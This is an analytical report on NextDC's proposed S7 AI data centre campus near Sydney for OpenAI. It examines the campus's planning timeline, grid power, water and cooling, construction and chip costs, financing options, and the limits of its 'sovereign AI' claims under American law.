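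NextDC submitted plans for S7 (application SSD-113934740) in mid-March 2026, according to Oladimeji, more than three months after it announced the MoU. By April, Blacktown City Council had received a request for advice on the application, according to Planning Alerts. The status on the state's page was still "Prepare SEARs" in May, but by July it had changed to "Prepare EIS", according to the trade site BTW Media, which meant that the state had issued its requirements and NextDC had to write the impact statement. In late August, NextDC told investors that planning works for S7 were continuing.

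Back-up generators may be one of the harder issues for that statement to address. At S4, NextDC's consultants found that running all 120 generators at once would push nitrogen dioxide above the one-hour limit at every place they modelled. Planners accepted this because the nearby Sydney West substation had not lost supply since 2005, according to the NSW Department of Planning, Housing and Infrastructure's *NEXTDC S4 Horsley Park State Significant Development Assessment Report* (2025). S7 would have 340 generators, and a failure at a shared substation could start the generators at several data centres at the same time.

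The NSW Government has since tightened its expectations. Under its *NSW Data Centre Guidelines* (2026), published in August, generators in Sydney should meet exhaust limits that may require catalytic filters. S7 would probably also need an environment protection licence, which S4 needs because it will store more than 2,000 tonnes of diesel.

### Was late 2027 ever realistic?

S4 is the best available comparison for judging whether NextDC can deliver the first phase of S7 in the second half of 2027 as planned, because it is nearby and has the same developer.

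| Step at S4 | Date | Months after SEARs |
|---|---|---|
| State issues SEARs | 27 October 2023 | 0 |
| EIS goes on exhibition | 26 July 2024 | 9 |
| NextDC asks to amend the plans | 3 September 2025 | 22 |
| Amended plans go on exhibition | 18 September 2025 | 23 |
| Press reports approval | 24 December 2025 | 26 |

NextDC's S4 data centre in Sydney took 26 months to go from the requirements issued by the NSW Department of Planning and Environment (2023) to the approval reported in The Motley Fool's *NEXTDC receives approval for new S4 Sydney Data Centre* (2025). The longest gap came after the first exhibition, while NextDC redesigned the site. Planners wanted less bulk near the neighbouring homes, and NextDC raised the power from 232 MW to 294 MW and added a high-voltage line. Public opposition does not explain the 26 months, because the first exhibition drew only two submissions from the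 public.

If the state issued S7's requirements in June 2026 and the rest of the approval process took as long as it did for S4, approval would come in about August 2028. NextDC's consultants allowed 54 months to build S4's four stages, an average of 13 to 14 months each, and the first stage includes the substation and power lines. On that schedule, S7's first phase would open in late 2029 at the earliest.

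In theory, approval could be faster. The state now promises SEARs within two months and no more than 75 days of its own assessment time for projects that address its guidelines. Suppose those terms had already applied and NextDC had submitted its application on the day it announced the MoU. With nine months for the EIS, as at S4, one for exhibition and two for NextDC's replies, consent would have come in late April 2027. That would have left NextDC eight months to build a data hall and connect it to the grid.

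Some work can start earlier under separate council approvals, as it did at S4, where contractors had already cleared and levelled the land. But that saves months at most, and NextDC did not apply for S7 until March 2026. The 2027 date was very unlikely from the start, and NextDC had reason to know this because it had spent two years in the same process with S4.

### How much electricity?

If the campus drew its full 612 MW all year, it would use:

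612 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 5.36 million MWh, or about 5.4 terawatt-hours (TWh)

Data centres use less power than their maximum because customers fill halls gradually, chips are not always busy, and cooling needs less power in winter. The load factor is average demand divided by maximum demand.

| Load factor | Average demand | Annual use | Share of average NSW demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 612 MW | 5.4 TWh | 6–8% |
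| 80% | 490 MW | 4.3 TWh | 5–7% |
| 60% | 367 MW | 3.2 TWh | 4–5% |

The last column uses the range for average demand given in Clayton Utz's *Transgrid's new Network Capacity Allocation Policy* (2026), which is 7.5 to 10 GW. All the figures assume 612 MW is the site's total power. If 612 MW is only the IT load, and cooling and other overheads add 30 per cent, the maximum rises to about 7 TWh.

EconoTimes' *Unsustainable* (2026) points out that Australia lacks good data on how much energy and water its data centres use, so the campus is difficult to compare with the national total. For New South Wales, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the eastern grid, forecasts that data centres will use 5 per cent of grid energy in 2026 and 11 per cent by 2030. On Clayton Utz's range, 5 per cent is roughly 3.3 to 4.4 TWh. At an 80 per cent load factor, a finished S7 would therefore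 use about as much electricity as all the state's data centres combined do today.

### Connecting to the grid

Most businesses take power from a local distribution network. A site as large as S7 would normally connect to the transmission network, which carries electricity at much higher voltages. Transgrid runs the transmission network in New South Wales.

For example, to connect S4, NextDC is to lay two 330-kilovolt lines for 2.6 km under public roads to the Sydney West substation, where workers will extend the site and add two connection bays. A new substation at S4 will then lower the voltage. NextDC has not named the major substation near S7, but Sydney West, in the same council area, is the most likely candidate.

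A nearby substation helps only if it has spare capacity. In September, w.media's *Transgrid warns Sydney data centre demand is stretching grid capacity* (2026) reported that existing capacity in Sydney was largely committed. Transgrid has identified ways to add more:

- Transgrid's *New transmission capacity in Sydney to be funded by data centres* describes up to 2 GW from a new substation at South Creek and other upgrades in western Sydney.
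- Transgrid's *Studies on augmentation supporting data centre connections in Western Sydney* gives 2.8 GW under a different set of assumptions. The work would include a second circuit on the line between Kemps Creek and Sydney West, another large transformer and equipment to hold the voltage steady.

In both cases data centres would have to pay. S7 alone would take between a fifth and a third of the new capacity.

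Many other developers want grid capacity too. By July 2026, data centre developers were seeking up to 28 GW in New South Wales, according to Clayton Utz, nearly three times the upper end of the range for the state's average demand. Much of this is speculative, since a developer may apply at several sites and build at one. The state's guidelines cite an estimate by the consultancy Oxford Economics that six in every seven megawatts are "phantom" demand, while utilities suggest that about 20 per cent of applications will proceed. Those estimates would still leave 4 to 5.6 GW. Not all of it would be in Sydney, but it could easily use up the capacity added by the planned upgrades.

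Transgrid's *Network Capacity Allocation Policy*, which took effect on 14 August, covers data centres and similar loads of 30 MW or more. Transgrid allocates capacity when a developer enters into a connection agreement, so an application alone does not reserve any. To make an allocation permanent, developers must also show progress on planning approval, construction, land, equipment and finance, according to w.media's *Transgrid sets six tests for data centres seeking NSW grid capacity* (2026).

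Transgrid has confirmed in writing to NextDC that the policy does not apply to S4, but NextDC has reported no such exemption for S7. NextDC has bought the S7 land but has no planning approval and has not committed to build, so it would struggle to secure a permanent allocation soon. Other developers could take the capacity first.

### The 2026 proposals on charges and supply

The state and national governments want data centres to pay more of the grid's costs. Large new loads can force network companies to upgrade the grid earlier, and existing rules may spread that cost across all customers. Mallesons' *Who pays for the grid* describes a request to change the national rules so that those who cause an upgrade pay for it. Its example is the Sydney Ring South project, which data centres would bring forward by three years at an extra cost of A$1 billion.

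New South Wales published its own proposals on 17 August, including a network upgrade fee of A$200,000 per megawatt and an entry bond of A$30,000 per megawatt, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *NSW Data Centre Guidelines and network connection consultation paper* (2026). For 612 MW, the fee would be about A$122 million and the bond about A$18 million. Together they are roughly 2 per cent of the A$7 billion reported for the campus, so they would probably not determine whether it goes ahead. NextDC would also have to pay for its own lines and substation.

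An access scheme that the state plans to develop in 2027 could matter more, because S7 may have to compete for scarce capacity to get its connection.

| Measure | Status | Would it reach S7? |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency limit (PUE of 1.3) in planning requirements | In use since late 2025 | Yes, it already does |
| Transgrid's allocation policy | In effect since 14 August 2026 | Yes, unless Transgrid exempts it |
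| NSW guidelines | Published August 2026 | Yes, the EIS would need to address them |
| NSW upgrade fee and bond | Proposed, and dependent on a bill | Yes, if they become law before S7 connects |
| National rules on renewable supply and firming | Recommendations, phasing in from 2027 | Probably |

The ten reforms in the state's consultation paper depend on the Electricity Infrastructure Investment Amendment Bill 2026. The paper does not itself change the law, as Corrs Chambers Westgarth (2026) notes. The national proposals are at an earlier stage. In August the Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the national electricity rules, recommended four reforms to energy ministers, according to Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026).

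NextDC told investors that the reforms would apply "at the point of new grid connection and planning approval" and would not affect its operating sites or its order book. S7 was neither an operating site nor part of the order book, so each month of delay makes the campus more likely to fall under the new rules.

### Would it bring new renewable energy?

Federal ministers said in December 2025 that the campus would get its electricity through long-term contracts with new wind, solar or battery projects, but the two companies did not say this.

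Such a contract is usually a power purchase agreement, in which a buyer promises to take a project's output for years at an agreed price. It can help the project's owner borrow the money to build. It adds little if the wind farm already exists or would have gone ahead anyway. The state's guidelines deal with this by counting only projects whose owners have not yet made a final investment decision. They also include these conditions:

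- agreements must last at least ten years
- wind must provide at least 40 per cent of the energy
- storage must equal at least 25 per cent of the generating capacity, for four hours
- from the data centre's fourth year of operation, the contracted energy must match its average annual use.

The minimum for wind is there because most agreements so far have been with solar farms, which produce nothing in the evening.

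At full load, S7 would need about 2.1 TWh of wind power and 3.2 TWh of solar power a year to meet these terms. If wind farms average 35 per cent of their maximum output and solar farms 25 per cent, S7 would have to support roughly 700 MW of wind and 1,470 MW of solar, plus about 540 MW of storage. The wind and solar capacity would be equal to about a fifth of the 10.2 GW of renewable generation the state approved between March 2023 and May 2026. This is possible but would take several very large contracts.

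Even then, on a still night the campus would draw on whatever the grid had available, including coal and gas. The renewable energy contracts need to match its electricity use only over a year, and the storage could carry its full load for about three and a half hours. The campus could also operate for its first three years before the matching rule applied.

Under the guidelines, data centres should also be able to cut their grid demand by 25 per cent for up to two hours without using diesel generators. At full load, S7 would have to cut about 153 MW, either by using batteries or by delaying some computing, such as training runs.

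NextDC said in August that customers might manage some of the renewable and firming requirements themselves (firming is supply that fills the gaps when wind and sunshine are low). The guidelines allow this, and a company of OpenAI's size may be well placed to sign such contracts. But S7 has no contracted customer, so nobody yet has a reason to buy 5 TWh a year for it. The ministers' claim describes what the campus might do if it goes ahead, and the planning process would be a better way than a press release to secure that promise.

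### The promise on drinking water

NextDC promised in December 2025 that cooling at S7 would not need ongoing drinking water. At first it hoped to use recycled sewage instead. Kaye and Qiu reported for Reuters in July 2026 that planning documents from April included this option, but that NextDC had since left talks with utilities because the pipeline had no planning permission. Scroggie told them, "In Western Sydney, the enabling infrastructure … is not yet in place." NextDC now plans to circulate liquid around the chips and remove the heat with fans.

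Sydney Water, the state-owned utility, had already said it could not supply enough drinking water for all of NextDC's S4 development, and capped supply at an average of 30.7 litres per second, or about 970 million litres a year. Recycled water might reach the area from 2028, too late for a campus that was supposed to open in 2027.

The promise does not cover the water needed to fill and top up the cooling loops, or water for construction and ordinary uses such as toilets and fire tanks. It also excludes the water that some power stations use to generate the campus's electricity. The amounts used on site should be small, but NextDC will have to give a figure because the state now requires new applicants to specify their water use.

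S7 would avoid the kind of water use planned for Goodman's Project Mars, a 90 MW data centre proposed for Lane Cove West. Project Mars would have used 510,009 cubic metres of drinking water a year, mostly lost through evaporative cooling, according to In the Cove's *Goodman Lodges Mars Road Lane Cove West Data Centre Development Application* (2026). Goodman dropped the plan after a community backlash, according to Information Age's *Controversial Sydney data centre plan scrapped* (2026).

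The next table estimates how much water several designs would use if they consumed 5.4 TWh of electricity a year. The water-use rate for Project Mars is based on the assumption that it would have run at 90 MW all year.

| Design | Litres per kWh | Annual use at S7's scale |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | 1.5 | 8.0 billion litres |
| Project Mars | 0.65 | 3.5 billion litres |
| State limit for a site with a PUE of 1.3 | 0.44 | 2.4 billion litres |
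| CDC's 504 MW campus at Marsden Park (target) | 0.01 | 0.05 billion litres |

techpartner.news' *NSW govt greenlights Southern Hemisphere's largest data centre* reports the Marsden Park target, which relies on air-based cooling with reused chilled water. Sydney's data centres together now use about 3.5 billion litres of water a year, less than 1 per cent of the city's demand, according to The Conversation's *Can Australia build one of the world's largest data centres?*. S7 could have doubled that amount if it used the same cooling as Project Mars. NextDC's promise is also stricter than the state's limit, so it would make a big difference if the company keeps it.

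### What dry cooling costs in electricity

NextDC declined to tell Kaye and Qiu whether its new cooling method would use more energy, and did not give a target power usage effectiveness (PUE). By 2025 it had cooled 50 MW of computing this way, about a twelfth of what S7 would need.

The state's limits give a rough idea of how much electricity it takes to save water. A data centre may have a PUE of up to 1.25 if it uses no more than 1 litre of drinking water per kilowatt-hour, or up to 1.3 if it uses no more than 0.44 litres. For 550 MW of computers running all year, moving from the first limit to the second would use about 0.24 TWh more electricity and save 2.7 billion litres of water, or about 90 kWh for every 1,000 litres saved. Desalinating 1,000 litres of seawater takes roughly 3 to 4 kWh.

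These are regulatory limits, and S7 could do better than either. Still, the gap is so wide that dry cooling looks like an expensive way to save water in a city with a desalination plant, and makes more sense as a response to a missing pipe. Hosseini (2026), in *What AI data centres really mean for Australia's water supply*, similarly argues that data centres' effects depend on where they are, which water they use and how they report it.

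The extra electricity could also reduce the computing capacity NextDC can sell. If the site may draw no more than 612 MW, an overhead of 15 per cent on the hottest afternoon leaves about 532 MW for computers, and 20 per cent leaves 510 MW. The difference would power roughly 7,500 GPUs.

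## What would the campus cost, and who would pay?

The A$7 billion that ministers and newspapers quoted in December 2025 would be roughly enough to pay for S7's buildings, power and cooling, but not the chips, which could cost another A$17 billion to A$28 billion. NextDC did not have A$7 billion to spare in 2026, because it had already committed most of its available money to other projects.

### The cost per megawatt

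Builders usually quote data centre costs per megawatt of IT load. The table shows the three published estimates on that basis, using 550 MW for S7 and 350 MW for S4, the capacity NextDC planned for S4 in early 2026.

| Estimate | Cost | Cost per MW |
|---|---|---|
| S7, widely reported | A$7 billion | A$12.7 million |
| S7, reported by Capital Brief | About A$7.6 billion | A$13.8 million |
| S4 and S7 together | More than A$15 billion | More than A$16.7 million |

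These estimates are hard to reconcile. If S7 cost A$7.6 billion, S4 would have to cost more than A$7.4 billion, or over A$21 million per megawatt, even though the same company is building both sites 8 km apart. S4's taller buildings and underground power lines probably explain only part of its higher cost per megawatt. The combined total may include equipment that customers pay for, or NextDC may have estimated the two sites' costs at different times. At the average cost per megawatt across both sites, S7 would cost about A$9.2 billion.

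Still, A$7 billion is a plausible price for the campus without its computers. Ecuyer (2026) put the cost of NextDC's prefabricated hyperscale sites, such as S4, at A$12 million to A$15 million, evidently per megawatt. At that rate, S7 would cost A$6.6 billion to A$8.3 billion.

NextDC's order book implies a similar cost. The company needs about A$7 billion of capital spending to deliver the 565 MW in that order book, according to Quartr's *NEXTDC (NXT) investor relations material* (2026), a machine-written summary of its October investor call. That is A$12.4 million per megawatt, though some of this capacity will go into existing buildings.

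The property firm JLL forecast a higher worldwide average for 2026, US$11.3 million per megawatt, or about A$16.4 million. (US dollar conversions in this section use the rate in Reuters' *NextDC pauses uncontracted projects after Australian data centre woes* (2026), where A$715 million equals US$492 million.)

As a rule of thumb, electrical equipment takes 40 to 50 per cent of a data centre's construction budget and cooling takes 15 to 20 per cent. At A$12.7 million per megawatt, S7 would need, for each megawatt, roughly A$5 million to A$6 million of transformers, switchboards, batteries and generators, and A$2 million to A$2.5 million of cooling. The land cost only about A$0.6 million per megawatt.

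### Could A$7 billion include the chips?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs US$50 billion to US$60 billion, of which about US$35 billion goes to Nvidia. For S7, Nvidia's share would be:

US$35 billion per GW × 0.55 GW ≈ US$19 billion ≈ A$28 billion

Huang benefits from high estimates, so a lower one is useful too. HSBC analysts estimated in 2024 that a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs would cost about US$3 million. S7 could power about 3,800 of these racks at 130 kW each. Together they would cost about A$17 billion, though newer racks cost more.

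The number of GPUs leads to the same conclusion. The Australian AI company Firmus has 55,000 GPUs for 155 MW of contracted capacity, according to Rask Media's *Why NEXTDC Raised $2.2 Billion* (2026). At that ratio, S7 would hold about 195,000 GPUs. That is close to the main estimate of 188,000 for racks drawing 190 kW each, but well below the roughly 274,000 GPUs in 3,800 of the older 130 kW racks. Dividing A$7 billion by 195,000 gives about US$25,000 per GPU, whereas HSBC's estimate is nearly US$42,000 per GPU, excluding the building.

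At Huang's prices, A$7 billion would buy only 80 to 96 MW of AI data centre, including the chips. That could cover a first phase, but news reports gave the sum for the whole campus, and it is close to what the buildings alone would normally cost. The A$7 billion almost certainly did not include the GPU supercluster.

| Cost | Rough amount | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| Land | A$353 million | NextDC, which has already bought it |
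| Buildings, power and cooling | A$7 billion to A$9 billion | NextDC, its lenders and perhaps partners, who would recover the money from rent |
| Chips and networking | A$17 billion to A$28 billion | OpenAI, or a company that rents computing to it |
| Electricity at 80% of full load | A$430 million a year, assuming A$100 per MWh | The tenant |

The chips would also need replacing sooner. Owners typically expect to use AI chips for about five or six years, while a substation or a concrete building can last for decades.

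### What NextDC could afford

NextDC's underlying EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, adjusted for unusual items) was A$248.8 million in the year to June 2026. At that rate, NextDC would take 28 years to earn A$7 billion. Its operating cash flow was A$99.9 million, while its capital spending was A$3,397 million, so it depended on lenders and investors to fund nearly all of its construction.

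NextDC had about A$8.7 billion of liquidity on 30 June, but only A$876 million was cash. Another A$7.1 billion was bank debt it had arranged but not yet borrowed, and A$700 million was an undrawn commitment from investors. Liquidity was almost the same on 30 September, according to NextDC's *M3 Melbourne Power Delay and Revised FY27 Guidance* (2026). The company raised about A$1 billion in between, so it probably used a similar amount in those three months.

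NextDC also needs the A$8.7 billion to fulfil its order book, so it may not have enough left to build S7. If those contracts need A$7 billion, about A$1.7 billion remains, plus whatever NextDC earns in the meantime. S7 would also cost roughly as much as all of NextDC's shares are worth. In November 2026, two competitors, Goodman Group and Digital Realty, bought 9.9 per cent of the company for A$715 million, which implies a value of about A$7.2 billion for all of its shares.

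### What the new money was for

NextDC arranged A$9.75 billion of new funding between August 2025 and July 2026, and added convertible notes in September.

| Funding | Amount | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Bank debt, August 2025 | A$3.5 billion | Senior, so these lenders have first claim |
| Bank debt, July 2026 | A$2.3 billion | Senior, due between 2031 and 2033 |
| Hybrid securities | A$1.7 billion | 100-year maturity; A$700 million not yet drawn |
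| Subordinated notes | A$750 million | Four years; effective fixed rate of 8.2% |
| New shares | A$1.5 billion | A$12.70 each |
| Convertible notes | A$1.1 billion | Due 2031; 1.75% interest |

Hybrid securities are debt with some features of shares. NextDC can postpone the interest, and holders rank behind all its other lenders. The Canadian pension investor La Caisse committed to buy the full A$1.7 billion of the securities. If another company takes over NextDC and NextDC does not redeem them, their interest rate rises by 5 percentage points, according to NextDC's joint release with La Caisse.

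The subordinated notes also rank behind the bank debt. NextDC priced them at 3.5 percentage points above a benchmark bank rate, according to its *A$750m Wholesale Notes Offer Successfully Priced and Allocated*, and then used swaps to fix the interest cost.

Holders of the convertible notes accept lower interest because they can exchange the notes for shares if the share price rises enough. NextDC expected to keep about A$1.006 billion after paying for hedges to limit the number of new shares, according to Telecompaper's *NextDC prices AUD 1.1 bn convertible notes to fund data centre pipeline*. Holders can demand repayment in September 2029, when NextDC may still be building S4.

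Most of the money raised in 2026 was for contracts that NextDC had already signed. The share issue was to fund its order book, including the new 250 MW at S4, and the company told investors that S7 would "follow in due course". When banks committed A$1.8 billion in May, which appears to have grown into the A$2.3 billion in July, NextDC (2026) again put recent contract wins first. The convertible notes were for the broader Australian development pipeline, which could include S7.

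### How a lease helps a developer borrow

A signed lease can let NextDC borrow more even before the customer starts paying rent. Its bank loans require earnings of at least 1.5 times net interest, a test called interest cover. Those earnings include the full annual amount expected from new contracts if billing is expected to start within 24 months, according to NextDC's *Financial Covenants* (2026).

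At June 2026, this rule added A$444 million to the A$262 million that NextDC had earned. The added amount includes contracts announced in July but not the delayed ones at M3. The last row below assumes that new debt would cost 7 per cent a year.

| | With signed contracts | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings counted | A$706 million | A$262 million |
| Interest cover | 5.9 times | 2.2 times |
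| Highest interest allowed | A$471 million | A$175 million |
| Room for extra debt | About A$5.0 billion | About A$0.8 billion |

NextDC cautioned that its cover ratio does not measure how much it can draw, since both interest and earnings will change. But the difference is large. The MoU with OpenAI does not count because it is not a customer contract, and even a binding contract for S7 would not count immediately. If the campus could start billing in late 2029, as S4's approval time suggests, the contract would first count at the December 2027 test.

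A lease also increases the value of the property a developer can offer as security. Valuers often estimate a building's value by dividing its yearly income by a capitalisation rate, the return that buyers expect from similar buildings. NextDC's valuer used rates of 6 to 6.25 per cent for M3 and S4, and the company raised its valuation of the two sites by A$624 million after signing long leases there.

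NextDC aims for yearly facility earnings of more than 10 per cent of a hyperscale site's original cost. For an A$7 billion campus, that would be more than A$700 million a year. The next table is based on the assumptions that a valuer would use A$700 million as the campus's income and that lenders will advance 60 per cent of its value.

| Capitalisation rate | Value of finished, leased campus | Loan at 60% |
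|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | A$11.2 billion | A$6.7 billion |
| 8% | A$8.8 billion | A$5.3 billion |
| 10% | A$7.0 billion | A$4.2 billion |

Loans could cover nearly the whole construction cost if investors trust the tenant, but NextDC and its partners might have to put in A$2.8 billion themselves if the tenant is riskier. Even with a trusted tenant, interest payments would limit borrowing. Interest on A$6.7 billion at 7 per cent would be A$470 million a year, and earnings would be only about 1.5 times that amount.

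### Is OpenAI a good enough tenant?

A lender would want to know several things about a lease with OpenAI:

- whether the parent company signs or guarantees it, or only a local subsidiary with few assets
- whether OpenAI must pay for capacity that it does not use
- whether the lease outlasts the loan, and what OpenAI owes if it leaves early
- whether another tenant could use the halls without an expensive refit.

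Contract length matters because a site that earns 10 per cent of its cost a year takes ten years to pay for itself, before interest. Firmus's customers must pay whether or not they use the computing, but their contracts last an average of 4.8 years, according to Rask Media. That may suit a company recovering the cost of chips, but it covers less than half of a building's payback period. If OpenAI rented computing at S7 from a neocloud, NextDC's lenders would rely on the neocloud's credit, and perhaps on a similarly short contract.

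OpenAI could afford S7's rent on its own. The rent would be somewhat higher than NextDC's earnings of A$700 million (about US$480 million) from S7, because it also has to cover operating costs. OpenAI had revenue of about US$13 billion in 2025, CNBC reported in February 2026. The chips would cost much more than the rent, up to US$3.9 billion a year if OpenAI spread their cost over five years.

OpenAI's other commitments are the greater worry. CNBC also reported that the company was losing money and expected to spend about US$600 billion on computing by 2030. S7 would be a small part of that, but OpenAI can meet the total only if its revenue grows greatly or investors keep funding it. Because OpenAI's finances change quickly, a lender deciding in late 2026 would need newer accounts, and would still have to judge whether the company could pay its rent in the 2030s.

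The chips would give the lender some protection. If OpenAI had put A$17 billion or more of equipment into S7, it would have a strong reason to keep up its payments for the building, which would be small by comparison. The protection would be weaker if another company owned the chips, or if they were several years old when OpenAI ran short of cash.

How reported that having OpenAI as anchor tenant would probably reduce the project's risk and help NextDC attract outside capital. A binding lease would show investors that the campus had a customer. To borrow on the best terms, NextDC might also need a guarantee from a financially stronger company, a large deposit or a second tenant.

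### Partners and land sales

NextDC planned to share the cost of S7 mainly through the joint venture it had been considering for that site and S4. According to NextDC's *1H26 Record Results*, the company would keep operational control. In April, it expected any deals to come in 2027 or later.

Suppose lenders provided 60 per cent of a A$7 billion cost and partners paid half of the rest. NextDC's share would be A$1.4 billion, slightly less than it raised from shareholders in April and May. In return, the partners would receive half of the profit left after interest. If buyers accepted a low capitalisation rate, NextDC could also sell part of a finished campus for more than it cost and use the gain for its next project.

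Ecuyer reported in March that investors were looking for a joint venture to reduce the risk from NextDC's debt. The best time to sell is after the risky stages are over, but NextDC needs the money before then. Quartr's summary of the October call describes the same problem at S4, where NextDC could get a better price once the site is complete and the remaining 115 MW has customers.

NextDC now seems to be putting S4 ahead of S7 in its search for partners. In August, it was considering joint ventures for S4, S7 and M5, its planned 1.2 GW campus in Melbourne. In November, it named only S4.

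NextDC has also considered selling development sites it does not need soon. Apart from some sites near homes, it expects no sales in the near term and has not decided to sell any particular site. Selling S7 might recover the A$353 million it paid for the land, or perhaps more if the sale included grid capacity. But NextDC would give up the prospect of A$700 million a year in earnings.

Issuing new shares would be an expensive alternative. NextDC's shares fell 42 per cent after its October announcement, according to Ganglani's *Community opposition just cost Australia's NextDC 42% of its market value* (2026). Raising A$7 billion at the price the two rivals paid in November would nearly double the number of shares. NextDC was not planning a share issue in October, according to Quartr.

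### Should NextDC build before it has a customer?

The case for building early is that a developer that waits for a contract may have nothing ready for a customer who needs capacity quickly. NextDC told the ASX stock exchange's magazine, in *Funding future tech*, that the period before revenue starts is when "capacity defines the next decade of cash flow".

NextDC's own record gives this some support. In June 2022 its contracts covered only 73 per cent of the capacity it had built. Two years later they covered 105 per cent, even though NextDC had kept building. Scroggie likewise described the 250 MW contract at S4 as the result of years of planning and investment. However, those earlier halls were much smaller than S7 and easier to fill.

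The first argument against is the financial risk of an empty building. One of S7's nine likely data centres, with about 61 MW, would cost roughly A$780 million. If NextDC financed it at 8.2 per cent, the rate on its subordinated notes, interest would cost A$64 million a year, about a quarter of NextDC's underlying EBITDA, even if the building stood empty. Stan (2026) pointed out in *NextDC raises A$1.1bn in convertible notes* that NextDC must repay the notes even if new capacity takes longer to earn money.

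NextDC was already spending far more than it earned. Morningstar's *Pure-play data center share raises capital to fund AI demand* put its free cash outflow at about A$3.9 billion over four years and forecast another A$8 billion over the next four. In August, before NextDC cut its plans, the spending forecast for a single year equalled about 60 per cent of everything it had spent since its founding, according to Morningstar's *ASX data centre share forecasts AI fuelled earnings surge*. Morningstar expected demand for AI to remain strong, but thought it very hard to tell how much capacity rival developers were adding.

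NextDC cannot build ahead of demand everywhere. It has a development pipeline of more than 5 GW, according to its *2026 AGM* (2026). At S7's cost per megawatt, building all of it would require about A$64 billion.

The argument against building without a contract is much stronger for S7. NextDC can't afford the full campus alone, and even one data centre would need expensive shared equipment such as the substation. Planning and grid studies, however, cost very little compared with construction. Holding the land already costs about A$29 million a year at 8.2 per cent, so it makes sense to use the wait to get the approvals that any tenant would need.

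## What would Australia gain from the campus?

OpenAI and NextDC promised that S7 would give Australia "sovereign" AI computing and thousands of jobs. A finished campus would let OpenAI store and process Australian data in Australia, which matters to some customers. But OpenAI would still control its models, American courts could still order it to hand over data, and the campus would probably create hundreds of permanent jobs rather than thousands.

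### Four meanings of "sovereign"

NextDC used "sovereign" four times in its follow-up release without defining it. OpenAI announced a "sovereign AI infrastructure partnership", but Ayres and the other ministers called it a "local AI infrastructure partnership" in their release. "Local" is more accurate, because S7 would fully meet at most one of the four common meanings of sovereign AI.

| Meaning | Would S7 meet it? | Why |
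|---|---|---|
| Data stays in Australia | Yes, if OpenAI's contracts require it | OpenAI could store and process the data at S7 |
| An Australian company is the operator | Partly | NextDC would run the building, but OpenAI or a neocloud would run the computers |
| Only Australian law governs access | No | OpenAI must also obey American law |
| Australians control the models | No | OpenAI owns them and decides who can use them |

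Keeping data in Australia takes more than local storage. A company can store a customer's files in Sydney and still send each question overseas for a model to answer. Storage needs little equipment, but running a model needs GPUs, so a large local cluster would make it easier for OpenAI to do both in Australia. But in December 2025 OpenAI didn't promise to handle all Australian requests at S7, and a customer would also need to ask about backups and overseas support staff.

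NextDC is Australian, though Digital Realty, one of the two rivals that bought into it in November 2026, is American. Some competitors have closer ties to the state. Federal investment bodies own about 47 per cent of CDC, for example, according to the government's National AI Plan. Whoever owns the building controls its doors and power supply, but the company running the computers controls the data.

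Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot give a similar list of four requirements in *The US government can shut off access to AI at will*: data stored in Australia under Australian law, data centres under Australian control, models that do not depend on a foreign provider, and freedom for Australia to set its own rules. S7 could meet the first requirement even though American law would also apply to the data.

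### What the critical infrastructure law requires

NextDC said S7's security, resilience and operating standards were "aligned to Australia's SOCI framework". This refers to the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), part of the Department of Home Affairs, sets out the main duties in CISC's *SOCI Act 2018 for data storage and processing*. The organisation responsible for a critical data centre must:

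- give the government details of its ownership and operations for a register
- report cyber incidents
- adopt a written risk management programme and follow it
- notify any outside provider that stores or processes business critical data for it.

The government can impose extra cyber security duties on assets it considers nationally significant. It can also intervene in an incident that would seriously harm Australia's prosperity, security or defence.

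The Act does not cover every large data centre. A commercial site counts as critical if its operator knows it is "wholly or primarily" serving government bodies, or handling business critical data for other critical infrastructure, such as a bank or hospital. Business critical data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people, according to CISC's *Critical Infrastructure Asset Class Definition Guidance*.

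S7 might not pass this test. NextDC's direct customer would be OpenAI, which might use the campus mostly to serve ordinary businesses and consumers. If the Act did not cover the site, NextDC could still follow the standards voluntarily, but the government could not use the Act to enforce them.

Even if the Act applies, it would not make the campus sovereign in the legal sense. It deals mainly with hacking, outages and undisclosed foreign influence, and would not stop an American court from ordering OpenAI to produce data.

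### How American law reaches data in Sydney

The main American law on this subject, the CLOUD Act, grew out of a drug investigation. In 2013, US officials obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not reach data held abroad. Congress passed the Act in 2018, before the Supreme Court had ruled, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains. A provider must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores that data.

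An American judge could issue a warrant for OpenAI chats stored at Eastern Creek if investigators first showed probable cause to believe that an account contained evidence of a crime. The warrant would apply even though NextDC is Australian, because OpenAI would control the data.

Australia and the United States signed an agreement on such requests in December 2021. It lets each country's authorities send orders directly to the other's technology companies when investigating crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The *Cloud Act Agreement Between the Governments of the U.S. and Australia* (US Department of Justice, 2021) forbids American authorities from using these orders to target Australian citizens, companies or government bodies, or anyone in Australia.

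That protection is weaker than it sounds because Article 10 of the agreement leaves each country's other legal powers untouched. American investigators can still seek an ordinary warrant without using the agreement.

The agreement gives OpenAI one extra defence. It could ask an American court to cancel or narrow an order if the target was neither American nor living in the United States and disclosure might break Australian law. The court could agree only if it found that disclosure would break Australian law and that the interests of justice favoured OpenAI's request.

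Intelligence agencies have separate powers. The Strategist's *Australia's copyright framework is a sovereign AI decision* points out that the United States and its Five Eyes partners, including Australia, can compel technology companies to give them access.

Most Australian businesses probably face little chance of an American warrant. The risk matters more to defence and government agencies, and to companies whose commercial secrets interest a foreign government.

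### What encryption and contracts can do

Encryption works well for stored files. If a hospital encrypts its records and keeps the only key, a cloud company that receives a warrant can hand over only scrambled data.

AI services are harder to protect this way because a model has to work on readable text. The hospital can encrypt a question on its way to S7, but OpenAI's software has to decrypt it before the model can answer. Some newer chips decrypt data only inside a protected area of the processor. This makes spying harder for other tenants and technicians, but the customer would still have to trust the OpenAI software running inside that area.

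Deleting data promptly may therefore help more, because a later warrant will yield little if OpenAI keeps no copy after answering. A court could still order the company to preserve or intercept future messages.

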